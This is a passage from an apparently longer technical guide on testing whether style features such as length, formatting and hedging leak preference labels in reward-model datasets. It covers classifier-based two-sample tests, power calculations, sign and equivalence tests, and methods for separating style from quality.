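Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt. Four ranked responses give six pairs, but those pairs are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Picking the winner of each pair by coin flip could give 64 patterns, only 24 of which correspond to an actual ranking. The solution is to shuffle the ranks within each prompt, rebuild the six pairs and repeat the analysis. *AgentFairBench* proves that, as with pairs, shuffling within each set of responses gives the exact null distribution when the sets are independent.

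Treating the six pairs as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For a classifier that gives each response a single style score, the standard deviation of the number of correct answers is 20% larger than the binomial formula gives, so a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time would give them nearly 9% of the time. Auditors with plenty of data can avoid the problem by picking one pair at random from each prompt and using the binomial test.

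### Choosing the style features

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives simple definitions for five features: length in characters, separate counts of double line breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks (which mark bold text), and the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. Lists, headers, hedges and apologies are sensible additions. All are easy to compute, but each can pick up something other than style.

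| Feature | How to measure it | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters or tokens | A gap of 20 tokens matters more between short responses than long ones |
| Paragraphs | Double line breaks | Code also contains blank lines |
| Bold text | Double asterisks, divided by two | Some programming languages use them for powers |
| List items | Lines that start with a bullet or number | The prompt may have asked for a list |
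| Exclamation marks | Count of "!" | Code and factorials use the same symbol |
| Hedges and apologies | Matches with a fixed list of phrases | Some hedges are accurate, and some apologies are refusals |
| Overlap with the prompt | Share of tokens that also appear in the prompt | Overlap may reflect relevance |

For length, Yang and colleagues used the two character counts, their difference and the log of their ratio. The log ratio is the same for 50 against 100 as for 500 against 1,000, and including it takes almost no extra work. Longer responses also contain more of everything, so raw counts of bold spans or hedges partly measure length again. Dividing these counts by the number of tokens gives a better idea of whether formatting or tone also differs.

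Even a few features can be informative. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* describes an audit by Namjoo and colleagues of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their classifier used six features based on negation, hedging and length, and did not take the question as input. Its AUC was 0.715, meaning it scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 71.5% of the time.

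Including every property that a program can count may defeat the purpose of the audit, because some of these properties measure quality rather than style. Spangher and colleagues, for example, trained models on the outputs of both programs that measure surface properties such as length and programs that check whether code compiles. This suits their aim of finding out how much of human preference a program can verify. In a style audit, however, the classifier could use a feature that records whether code compiles to tell chosen from rejected responses by quality.

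### Choosing the classifier and the score

Logistic regression is a good starting point. It needs little data and trains in seconds, and each weight shows which way a feature shifts the prediction when the other features stay the same. Its main limitation is that it treats each feature's effect as linear and adds the effects together. In the example where raters preferred 100 words to 200, 200 to 300 and 300 to 100, the chosen response is longer by −100, −100 and 200 words. These differences sum to zero, so logistic regression on the length difference would learn a weight of zero, although a decision tree could label every pair correctly.

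Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, recommend random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In one of their examples, each of five features had the same distribution in both samples, but two of the features were correlated in only one sample. With 300 items per sample, the forest detected the difference (p = 0.0099), and those two features could be identified from its measure of feature importance. They found that forests do especially well when individual features have different distributions in the two samples. When the samples differ mainly in how features vary together, a kernel test, which compares the similarity of items within and between samples, may do better.

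Random forests also don't need a separate test set. Each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out about a third of the items, which can serve as its test data. Hediger and colleagues found that this made their test substantially more powerful. The errors depend on one another in complicated ways, so the p-value has to come from shuffling the labels. In a preference dataset with several pairs per prompt, the resampling should leave out all of a prompt's pairs together, which standard software may not do by default.

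Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a more flexible classifier can find more complicated patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer items for the test. In their experiments, making the classifiers more flexible brought no significant improvement. Auditors can compare any number of classifiers on the training set, but they should test only one on the held-out pairs, because testing several and reporting the best result would make the p-value too small.

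Accuracy is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident the classifier is. Suppose that the classifier gives the right answer a 90% probability in one pair and a 49% probability in another. It gets one right and one wrong, so its accuracy is no better than chance. The average log odds of the right answer also reflect its confidence. They are 2.20 for the first pair and −0.04 for the second, an average of 1.08, whereas a useless classifier would average zero or less.

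Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, built a test on this kind of score. They show that no other test has more power in large samples if the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough. In a simulation with 100 features and 100 items per sample, their test was more powerful than the accuracy test with both classifiers they tried. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, likewise criticise the accuracy test for setting aside part of the data and reducing each answer to right or wrong. On a catalogue of astronomical objects, tests that used the whole sample missed fewer differences than the accuracy tests.

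A reasonable compromise for preference pairs is to calculate the p-value from the average log odds, using within-pair swaps, and to report accuracy as the effect size. Other measures can be harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues used a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each label. Their classifier scored 47.3 rather than 50 after they shuffled the information it relied on, so readers can't simply compare its other scores with 50.

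### Classifiers that receive more than style

A classifier trained on full text, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or a language model's internal activations may distinguish chosen from rejected responses by quality alone, because these inputs contain information about quality as well as style.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, ran two-sample tests of this kind on model activations. They fed chosen and rejected responses from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar into models from three families. A t-test on the direction of greatest variation found a significant difference in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model family. A kernel test on the full activations, with 250 chosen and 250 rejected responses, was also significant in all combinations but one, Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback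 (p = 0.11).

Galatolo and Beloucif interpret the separation as a sign of how language models represent response quality. When they shuffled the labels, the separation disappeared, so it wasn't an artefact of the plots. It also appeared in Llama 2, which came out before Nectar and so can't have memorised Nectar's labels. Neither check rules out style as the cause, however. If Nectar's chosen responses are longer or contain more lists, the activations could separate them for that reason.

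The study also shows why held-out accuracy is a useful measure. Galatolo and Beloucif report values of Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, of 2.63 to 3.75. For a single normally distributed feature, a d of 2.63 would let a classifier reach about 91% accuracy. But their linear classifiers reached only about 60% on HH-RLHF and just over 75% on Nectar. Small gaps probably add up over the many dimensions of the activations, which makes the total distance look large even though the two groups mostly overlap.

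Their results also illustrate why it helps to remove what the two responses share. When they averaged activations over the prompt as well as the response, they could no longer tell the chosen and rejected groups apart.

### Testing readable patterns one at a time

A style-only classifier can only use the features that an auditor thought to include. UNMASK, the automated search by Ravuru and Srivastava, uses a language model to propose features instead. The model reads examples without their labels and writes candidate patterns, such as "more than three bullet points", as short pieces of code that return true or false. A second model checks that each piece of code matches its description.

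The search then tests each pattern on one part of the data with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table of counts this lopsided if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 95 useless patterns and a 5% threshold, about five would pass by chance, so Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns that pass. Those patterns must then pass again on a second part of the data.

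The results varied greatly between sections of RewardBench 2. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the outcome when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Section | Significant patterns | Example | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | "Sorry" or "apologies" | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 |
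| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | – | – |

In the Focus section, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected. The odds ratio implies about 42% for shorter responses. Bullet points and bold text were also more common in rejected responses. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as further evidence of the format bias that Zhang and colleagues documented, but Zhang and colleagues mostly found the opposite, with more formatting in chosen responses. A reward model that favours long, heavily formatted responses would do badly on this section.

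In the full list for the Safety section, the pattern with an odds ratio of 161 requires both a refusal phrase and a prompt about personal information, so it depends on the user's request as well as the response's style. Apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5.

The number of significant patterns is a poor guide to how biased a section is. In Focus, "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words" count as two patterns, although they measure nearly the same thing. In Ties, one significant pattern is the presence of *Harry Potter* house names, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise specific to one topic. Presumably the benchmark has a question about the houses, and naming one is the right answer.

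A pattern like that can pass the second test because the search balances the two parts of the data by label, not by prompt. Answers to the same question can end up in both parts, so the second test isn't fully independent. The yes/no patterns also compare responses across prompts, which brings back the problem of haikus and business plans. For example, a pattern that checks whether a response exceeds 300 words can't distinguish two longer responses to the same prompt, even if one is twice as long as the other.

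The zero for precise instruction following is also ambiguous. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the section may have no surface differences, or may have some that the 95 candidate patterns could not express. A classifier that combines many small differences can reach an accuracy clearly above 50% even if each difference fails its own test. An auditor can use the two methods together by running a search like UNMASK on the training prompts to suggest features, adding those features to the style-only classifier, and running the paired test on prompts that the search never used.

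### The closest published test

No published study appears to have run exactly this test on a preference dataset, with a classifier restricted to style differences within pairs and a p-value computed from the binomial distribution or by swapping the chosen and rejected labels within pairs. All the parts are standard, and developers may well have run the test privately.

The audit by Yang and colleagues is the most similar to this test. They trained logistic regression on pairs of emotion descriptions, using only each description's length and which system wrote it. The regression scored 65.8, with a 95% interval of 63.2 to 68.2. A seven-billion-parameter language model that read the descriptions scored 66.5, and one that also received the video and audio scored 66.8.

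Most of that performance came from knowing which system wrote each description. The system's identity probably causes style differences, but it isn't a style feature. The closest part of their audit to a style-only test is the classifier that used length alone, which had an F1 score of 56.1, with an interval of 53.3 to 59.1. That suggests a real but modest length difference, although an F1 score doesn't translate directly into the held-out accuracy that the paired test would give.

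## How many pairs the test needs

A test that finds no style difference may have used too few pairs. Auditors can estimate how many they need before they start by using Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that exists.

### The power formula

Their Theorem 1 depends on the number of held-out pairs n, the effect size ε (the classifier's expected held-out accuracy minus one half) and the critical value z, which is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level:

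power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

If style and label are unrelated, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so the test is significant when accuracy exceeds a cut-off of 1/2 + z/(2√n). If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the observed accuracy varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1/4 − ε²)/√n. The power is the probability that the observed accuracy exceeds the cut-off.

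With 620 held-out pairs, the cut-off is 53.3%. If the true accuracy is 55%, the observed accuracy varies around 55% with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. The cut-off is then 0.85 standard deviations below the expected accuracy, so the test detects the difference 80% of the time.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of held-out pairs needed at the 5% level.

| True held-out accuracy | Held-out pairs for 80% power | Held-out pairs for 90% power |
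|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 210 |
| 55% | 620 | 850 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 5,300 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 21,400 |
| 50.4% | 97,000 | 134,000 |

For 80% power, n is roughly 1.55/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of pairs needed. The 5,000 held-out pairs in the earlier example give at least 80% power for any accuracy above about 51.8%.

Nobody knows ε in advance. *Comparative Separation* (2026), which tests classifiers for fairness using comparative judgments, estimates power beforehand to decide whether to collect more test data. A pilot sample can provide such an estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sets aside 15% of each dataset as a pilot, uses it to plan a study with 80% power at the 5% level, and checks the plan on 500 resamples of the held-out data.

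A pilot is less reliable when ε is small. With 1,000 held-out pilot pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.6 points, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% could easily score 50% or 54%. If it scored 54%, the test would be planned with 960 pairs when it needs 3,900. It is safer to choose the smallest ε that would matter and calculate the number of pairs from that.

### Dividing the pairs between training and testing

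The ε in the formula is for the classifier the auditor trains, which is usually worse than the best possible one. Using more pairs for training raises ε but lowers n. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this trade-off without giving a rule for the best split.

The 2016 version of *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*, by Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, includes a formula from Raudys and Young for the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on limited data. Adapted to style differences within pairs, it becomes

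accuracy ≈ Φ(Δ / √(1 + d/(mΔ²)))

Here d is the number of features, m is the number of training pairs, and Δ is the size of the average style difference in standard deviations. The formula assumes normally distributed features. With unlimited training data, the accuracy is Φ(Δ). With few training pairs and many features, the classifier's weights are mostly noise and its accuracy falls towards 50%.

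Suppose an auditor has 10,000 pairs and the best possible linear classifier would score 52% (Δ = 0.05). The table combines this formula with Theorem 1.

| Training pairs | Held-out pairs | Expected accuracy, 10 features | Power, 10 features | Power, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 50.9% | 52% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 51.2% | 66% | 32% |
| 3,500 | 6,500 | 51.4% | 71% | 39% |
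| 5,000 | 5,000 | 51.5% | 68% | 39% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 51.6% | 43% | 27% |

Training on 80% of the data, a common choice, works poorly here. It gives the most accurate classifier in the table but leaves too few pairs for testing to show that the accuracy is real. Power changes little between 3,500 and 5,000 training pairs, so the exact split isn't critical. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of treatment effects, where power follows an "upside-down U" that is nearly flat around its peak.

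In the last column, the auditor adds 30 features that carry no information, and the best achievable power drops from 71% to about 40%. Álvarez-Ayllón and colleagues simulated two samples that differed only in the spread of one dimension, and every method they tried missed the difference more often as they added uninformative dimensions. They note that each new feature in their own application tends to be informative, in which case adding it can help. A short list of plausible style features is therefore better than a long list of everything a program can count, at least when pairs are scarce.

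The best training share also grows with the number of features. The 2021 version of *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* proves that an even split between training and test data is best for a linear classifier when the number of features grows in proportion to the data and the difference is weak. By contrast, with 10 features and 100,000 pairs, the formula above gives a best training share of only about 16%.

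Cross-fitting rotates the training and test groups, so every pair counts in the test. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) uses cross-fitting to check whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match real labels. A second classifier is trained to tell real labels from labels drawn at random from the predictions. The paper proves that the combined result is approximately normal if the second classifier is stable, meaning that replacing one training item barely changes its scores. A style-only classifier may not be stable enough when the difference is weak, because its weights are then mostly noise. Within-pair label swaps therefore remain the safer way to get the p-value.

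### How much the classifier test gives up

Another kind of test might need fewer pairs. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman compared a linear classifier's accuracy with Hotelling's test, which directly measures the distance between the two samples' average features. They expected that training a classifier might be wasteful, since it solves a harder problem than deciding whether two samples differ.

For normally distributed samples with a known, shared covariance, the classifier test loses only a constant factor. The amount of data it needs grows at the best possible rate as the number of features rises or the difference shrinks. At a fixed signal strength, power approaches 100% as long as the sample grows faster than the square root of the number of features, whereas learning an accurate classifier takes a sample that grows in proportion to the number of features.

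The 2021 version shows that the classifier test needs at least √π ≈ 1.77 times as many items as Hotelling's test, so a job that takes 1,000 items with Hotelling's test takes at least about 1,770 with a classifier. The classifier test needs more items partly because it splits the data and partly because it reduces each answer to right or wrong. The difference is smaller when extreme values are common, as they probably are for counts of bold spans or list items. The 2021 version also proves a weaker result that holds for every kind of classifier. If the classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed amount, the test's power approaches 100% as the sample grows.

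*Minimax optimal testing by classification* (Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy, 2023) extended the theory beyond normal distributions. A minimax analysis measures how much data a test needs in the worst case within a class of distributions. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy found that classifier tests match the best possible sample size, up to constant factors, for several broad classes, including smooth distributions and distributions over a finite set of values. They had suspected that reducing a classifier's output to yes or no would waste too much information. In a few cases, their guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

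These results are reassuring, but a minimax rate ignores constant factors, and a factor of 1.77 could mean an auditor has to pay for thousands of extra labels. Because the rate ignores constants, the results are also compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that a test using the classifier's probabilities has more power than one using its accuracy.

The 2021 version recommends using a powerful test for a specific kind of difference if the analyst can say exactly what to look for and such a test exists. A classifier is more useful when data are plentiful and the possible differences are hard to specify. Both situations come up in a style audit.

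### Leakage in a small share of pairs

Suppose that in 1% of pairs exactly one response contains an emoji, and that raters choose it 90% of the time regardless of quality. Style has no connection with the label in the other 99%. Even a classifier that has learned the emoji rule perfectly scores only

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 50% = 50.4%

The test then needs about 97,000 held-out pairs for 80% power, because nearly all of them are coin tosses that add noise.

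The sign test avoids this by ignoring pairs in which the two responses have the same value of the feature. It then counts how often the chosen response has the higher value among the remaining k pairs. If the feature is unrelated to the label, this count follows a Binomial(k, 1/2) distribution.

If eight pairs have an emoji in only one response, the emoji response wins seven or more of them by chance in 9 of 256 equally likely outcomes, or 3.5% of the time. If raters choose the emoji response 90% of the time, it wins seven or more 81% of the time. Eight such pairs are therefore enough for a test at the 5% level. The number of these pairs varies from sample to sample, so the auditor needs about 1,100 pairs in total for 80% power, roughly one ninetieth of what the accuracy test needs.

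Leakage on this scale matters because Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model a strong preference for lists by training it on data in which only 0.7% of pairs were biased. If nothing else in that dataset had revealed which response was chosen, a perfect style-only classifier would have been 50.35% accurate. Reliably distinguishing that accuracy from chance would take about 126,000 held-out pairs, more than the whole dataset contained. A sign test on lists would have found about 500 pairs that differed in list use, with the list chosen in all of them.

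Gerber and colleagues give a more general reason why accuracy is a poor guide here. Consider any rule that flags some responses. Let s be the difference between the shares of chosen and rejected responses that it flags, and let τ measure how evenly it divides the responses, from near zero for a rule that flags almost nothing to 1/4 for one that flags half of them. The number of test items that guarantees a given error rate is proportional to

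(1/s) × (1 + τ/s)

In the emoji example, a rule that flags only responses with emojis has s = 0.008 and τ of at most about 0.005. A rule with the same s that flags half of all responses is equally accurate, but it has τ = 0.25 and its guarantee requires about 20 times as many items. Gerber and colleagues conclude that a classifier built for testing should maximise the power of the test, even if the resulting rule is very unbalanced.

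Leakage can also be confined to one kind of prompt or one source of data. *Global and local two-sample tests via regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2019) uses regression to test for differences both overall and in particular regions of the data. For preference data, it is simpler to run the sign test separately for each source, annotator group or type of prompt. This also catches effects that cancel out in the full dataset, such as one group of raters favouring lists and another avoiding them.

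### Testing many features

An auditor rarely knows in advance that emojis are the problem. Suppose they run sign tests on 40 features, none of which is related to the label. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the features are related. The auditor also has to test for a preference in either direction, because raters might like or dislike emojis. With both adjustments, at least 19 of 22 differing pairs have to point the same way, which happens 83% of the time if the true rate is 90%. The auditor then needs about 2,500 pairs in total instead of about 1,100, still far fewer than 97,000.

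The correction adds more pairs when the split between chosen and rejected responses is closer to even. If the chosen response has the higher value in 60% of differing pairs, one sign test in a known direction needs about 150 of them, as in the first table. Testing 40 features in both directions raises this to about 410.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap, as UNMASK's word-count patterns did. The auditor can instead randomly swap the chosen and rejected labels within pairs, repeat all 40 sign tests and record the smallest p-value. Doing this 999 times shows how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance, given how the features overlap. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure used in UNMASK is more lenient, so it is better suited to a first search for suspicious features than to deciding which pairs to delete.

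The auditor can also search the training pairs for the most lopsided feature and test only that one on the held-out pairs. This needs no correction, however many features the search covered, but it can miss a second lopsided feature. If the auditor subdivides the data by source or prompt type, every feature in every subgroup counts as a separate test, so forty features and ten sources make 400 tests.

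### Significant but tiny differences

With a very large dataset, a classifier's accuracy can be significantly above chance even though the classifier is almost useless for predicting labels. Suppose the auditor holds out 100,000 pairs and the classifier labels 50.3% of them correctly. The standard deviation under the null hypothesis is 0.16 points, so the result is 1.9 standard deviations above chance and the p-value is 0.03.

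Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a test of exact equality will eventually reject any realistic hypothesis as the sample grows. In real datasets, chosen and rejected responses never have precisely the same style, so with enough pairs the test will always find a difference.

A confidence interval is more informative. For the 100,000 pairs, the 90% interval is 50.04% to 50.56%. (A 90% interval matches a one-sided test at the 5% level because it leaves out 5% at each end.) The interval excludes 50%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the classifier's true accuracy is probably within 0.6 points of 50%.

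The auditor should also decide in advance how large a difference would justify action. Chen and Lei build this tolerance into the null hypothesis, so their test rejects only if the difference is clearly larger than the tolerance. The earlier result of 54% on 5,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.7 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the result is 2.8 standard errors above the limit, and the test rejects. With a tolerance of 3 points, it is only 1.4 standard errors above, and the test does not reject.

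Setting the tolerance in advance prevents the auditor from choosing 2 or 3 points to get the conclusion they prefer. Chen and Lei also suggest reporting the smallest tolerance at which the test would not reject, so that readers can apply their own standard. In this example, that tolerance is 2.8 points.

### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result doesn't support the claim dataset owners often want to make, that their data have no style problem. If a classifier labels 503 of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly, the p-value is about 0.4, but the 90% interval for its accuracy extends to 52.9%. The data are compatible with no style difference, but also with one that might matter.

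An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses. As Liu and Gandy explain, its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a margin set in advance, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin. Drug researchers developed the method to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

For classifier accuracy, the test rejects the claim that accuracy is at least 50% plus the margin if the upper end of the 90% interval is below that value. With a margin of 1 point, the 100,000 pairs pass because the upper end of their interval, 50.56%, is below 51%. The same data therefore show a difference that is both statistically significant and smaller than the margin. The 1,000 pairs fail, despite having the same observed accuracy.

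If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the test needs about 3,900 held-out pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and 15,500 with a 1-point margin. If the true accuracy is 50.5%, the 1-point margin needs about 62,000 pairs, because the test has to distinguish 50.5% from 51%.

Chen and Lei show that a classifier's held-out performance gives a lower bound on how different two samples are, because a better classifier might separate them more clearly. After a pass, the auditor can therefore say that this classifier, with these features, is unlikely to exceed 51%, but can't rule out that another classifier would. To check whether the test can detect a small difference, the auditor can plant one in a copy of the data, for example by swapping labels until the longer response wins slightly more often, and run the whole procedure again. If the classifier misses the planted difference,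 its earlier pass is weak evidence that the chosen and rejected responses have the same style.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish weak, widespread differences from strong, rare ones. An accuracy of 50.3% could mean that raters lean very slightly towards longer responses in every pair, or that they choose the emoji response 90% of the time in 0.75% of pairs. Both datasets would pass with a 1-point margin, but 750 of the 100,000 pairs in the second have a strong bias.

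Each important feature therefore needs its own equivalence test, restricted to the pairs that differ on it. The auditor uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large lean towards the feature and one to rule out a large lean away from it. Suppose 2,000 pairs differ in bold type and the response with more bold is chosen in 1,010 of them. The 90% interval is 48.7% to 52.3%, which lies within a margin of 45% to 55%, so both tests rule out a large lean. With only 100 differing pairs, the interval would be about 16 points wide, too wide to fit inside that 10-point margin.

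Liu and Gandy's own tests are kernel tests, so they don't depend on how well someone trained a classifier. The version based on a normal approximation gives too many false passes when the margin is small. The version based on resampling controls them better but has less power. Both would need changes for preference pairs because they assume independent samples. Their margin is also a kernel distance, which is much harder to interpret than a percentage of pairs. Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin to the smallest difference that the test could detect with a chosen power. That seems unsuitable for a style audit, because the acceptable amount of bias shouldn't depend on how many pairs the auditor has.

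### Several pairs from one prompt

All the numbers so far apply to datasets with one pair per prompt. When several pairs share a prompt, a classifier often gets them all right or all wrong. For example, if a user asks for a one-line answer, a classifier that favours long responses may get every pair from that prompt wrong. Four pairs from the same prompt therefore provide less information than four pairs from different prompts.

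A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

where g is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on two pairs from the same prompt. With 10,000 held-out pairs, four per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 6,250. With ten per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is only 2,700, which is too few to detect an accuracy of 52% with 80% power.

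Extra pairs from the same prompts soon add little. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of pairs from one prompt is worth no more than five independent pairs. Additional labels are generally more useful on new prompts.

When four responses to a prompt are ranked, the 20% larger standard deviation found earlier means that the six resulting pairs provide as much information as about 4.2 independent pairs. A dataset with 10,000 such rankings contains 60,000 pairs but provides only as much information as roughly 41,500 independent ones.

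An auditor can estimate the loss in effective sample size by resampling whole prompts and measuring how much the accuracy varies. Suppose 5,000 held-out pairs give a standard error of 1.0 percentage points this way, instead of the 0.7 expected from independent pairs. The effective sample size is then 0.25 / 0.01² = 2,500, which is the number to compare with the first table. Near-duplicate prompts should count as one prompt in the resampling, because a dataset with thousands of slightly reworded requests has far fewer independent prompts than rows.

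## Separating a style difference from a quality difference

Longer responses can win because they are better, as in the invented arithmetic dataset, so a significant classifier test doesn't establish style-label leakage. Suppose a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One response says "Yes, that's fine." The other warns that the combination can strain the kidneys and suggests paracetamol instead. Raters choose the longer response because of the warning.

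*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where users compare language models, shows how hard it is to separate style from quality. When the researchers adjusted each model's rating for style, the change in rating had a correlation of −0.98 with how much formatting the model used. The votes fit two explanations. Voters may like formatting, in which case the adjustment removed a bias, or stronger models may organise their answers better, in which case it removed real quality.

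Let q be the quality difference between responses A and B, and let d be their style difference, as before. Without leakage, the probability that raters choose A depends only on q. An auditor can test for leakage by comparing pairs of equal quality, adding quality to the regression, or changing the style of responses and asking people to judge them again.

### Comparing pairs of equal quality

The simplest method is to keep only the pairs in which the two responses are equally good and run the paired test on those. This works best when a program or an answer key can verify correctness. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 maths pairs contains 2,000 in which both answers are correct, and raters chose the longer answer in 1,080 of them. That is 54%, or 3.6 standard deviations above chance, and a difference in correctness can't explain it.

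Two correct solutions can still differ in clarity, and the longer one may be the only one that shows its working. Expert scores cover more aspects of quality than an answer key, but they depend on the expert. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked two groups to compare short literary passages by professional writers with passages by prompted language models. Graduates of creative writing programmes strongly preferred the human writing for quality (an odds ratio of 0.13 for the AI passages), while general readers preferred the AI passages (1.82). The graduates also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did (a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

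If general readers had labelled such a dataset, their taste for AI prose would look like leakage when the auditor matched pairs on the graduates' scores, but much of it would count as quality when the auditor matched on the readers' own scores. The auditor therefore has to decide whose idea of quality the labels are meant to record.

Pairs of unequal quality can also help separate style from quality. Suppose the better response wins 80% of the time when it is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter. If the two effects simply add up, starting from a 50% chance of winning, being better adds 25 percentage points and being longer adds 5. This comparison needs plenty of pairs of both kinds, which statisticians call overlap. Counting how often the better response is longer will show whether the dataset has enough of each.

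### Adding quality to the regression

Regression uses all the pairs instead of only the matched ones. The style-only classifier becomes

P(A chosen) = σ(w · d + b · q)

where the weights w now describe the effect of style at a given quality difference. This assumes that quality affects the log odds in a straight line, or that the auditor has modelled the curve. It also assumes that q includes every aspect of quality that goes with style.

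The best-known early use in this field is style control on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous responses. LMSYS, the group behind the site, introduced it in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang started from a regression with one strength coefficient per language model and added terms for the differences between the two responses in length, headers, bold text and lists. They divided each length difference by the two responses' combined length. Length had by far the largest effect of these style features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking.

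Li and colleagues warn that longer responses may also have more substance, for example when a response to a reasoning question explains its steps. The site, now called Arena, later extended the method to sentiment and gave a similar warning. This limitation is serious for an audit because style control accounts for which models wrote the responses but not for how good each response was. If one model gives a thorough, correct answer to one question and a short, wrong answer to another, the regression can attribute the effect of that difference in quality to length.

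#### Length and formatting at the same accuracy

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) includes an accuracy score for each response in its estimates of preferences from 115,396 English-language Arena votes on 105 language models. Another model, GLM 5.2, scored every response from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. Differences between language models' average scores made up only 9% of the variation in accuracy, so controlling only for which model wrote a response, as Arena did, leaves most of that variation uncontrolled.

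The regression includes the accuracy score, an effect for each language model and 13 features of the response, most of them stylistic. It allows each step on the accuracy scale to have its own effect and tastes to vary between users and prompts. The table shows how often an average user would choose a response over an otherwise identical one. The win rates for emojis, bold text, lists and hedging are calculated from the published coefficients.

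| Difference between the responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Includes a table | 54% |
| Includes an emoji | 52% |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 51% |
| One standard deviation more lists or headers | 50–51% |
| Includes tentative hedging | 48% |

One standard deviation of length is roughly a threefold difference in tokens, judging from the 10th and 90th percentiles (81 and 1,700 tokens). Tripling the length therefore helps a response slightly more than raising its accuracy from 7 to 10. Lists and headers make almost no difference once the model includes length, which suggests that much of their raw association with winning comes from length.

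Users' tastes vary widely around these averages. An estimated 42% of users prefer a response without a table, 46% dislike emojis and 9% prefer shorter responses. The longer response's win rate also depends on the prompt, rising from 60% to 66% when one of the study's three prompt scores is one standard deviation higher.

Responses with the same accuracy can still differ in quality, because a longer one may cover more of what the user asked. The accuracy judge was instructed to ignore coverage, so the 60% win rate probably overstates leakage. It is still strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't explain the preference for length.

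#### When the same person chooses and scores

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,168 comparisons of medical answers in which the clinician who chose between two responses also rated the quality of both. The researchers used a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless model and approaches 1 for a perfect one, to measure how well different features predicted the choice. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731.

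The two groups of features overlap, because 0.551 and 0.588 add up to far more than 0.731. Once accuracy and harmlessness are in the model, the other features add at most 0.18. That 0.18 isn't an estimate of leakage, because the other features include clarity and completeness, which are aspects of quality. A style audit would keep all the clinicians' ratings in the model and measure how much length adds.

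### Reversing which response is longer

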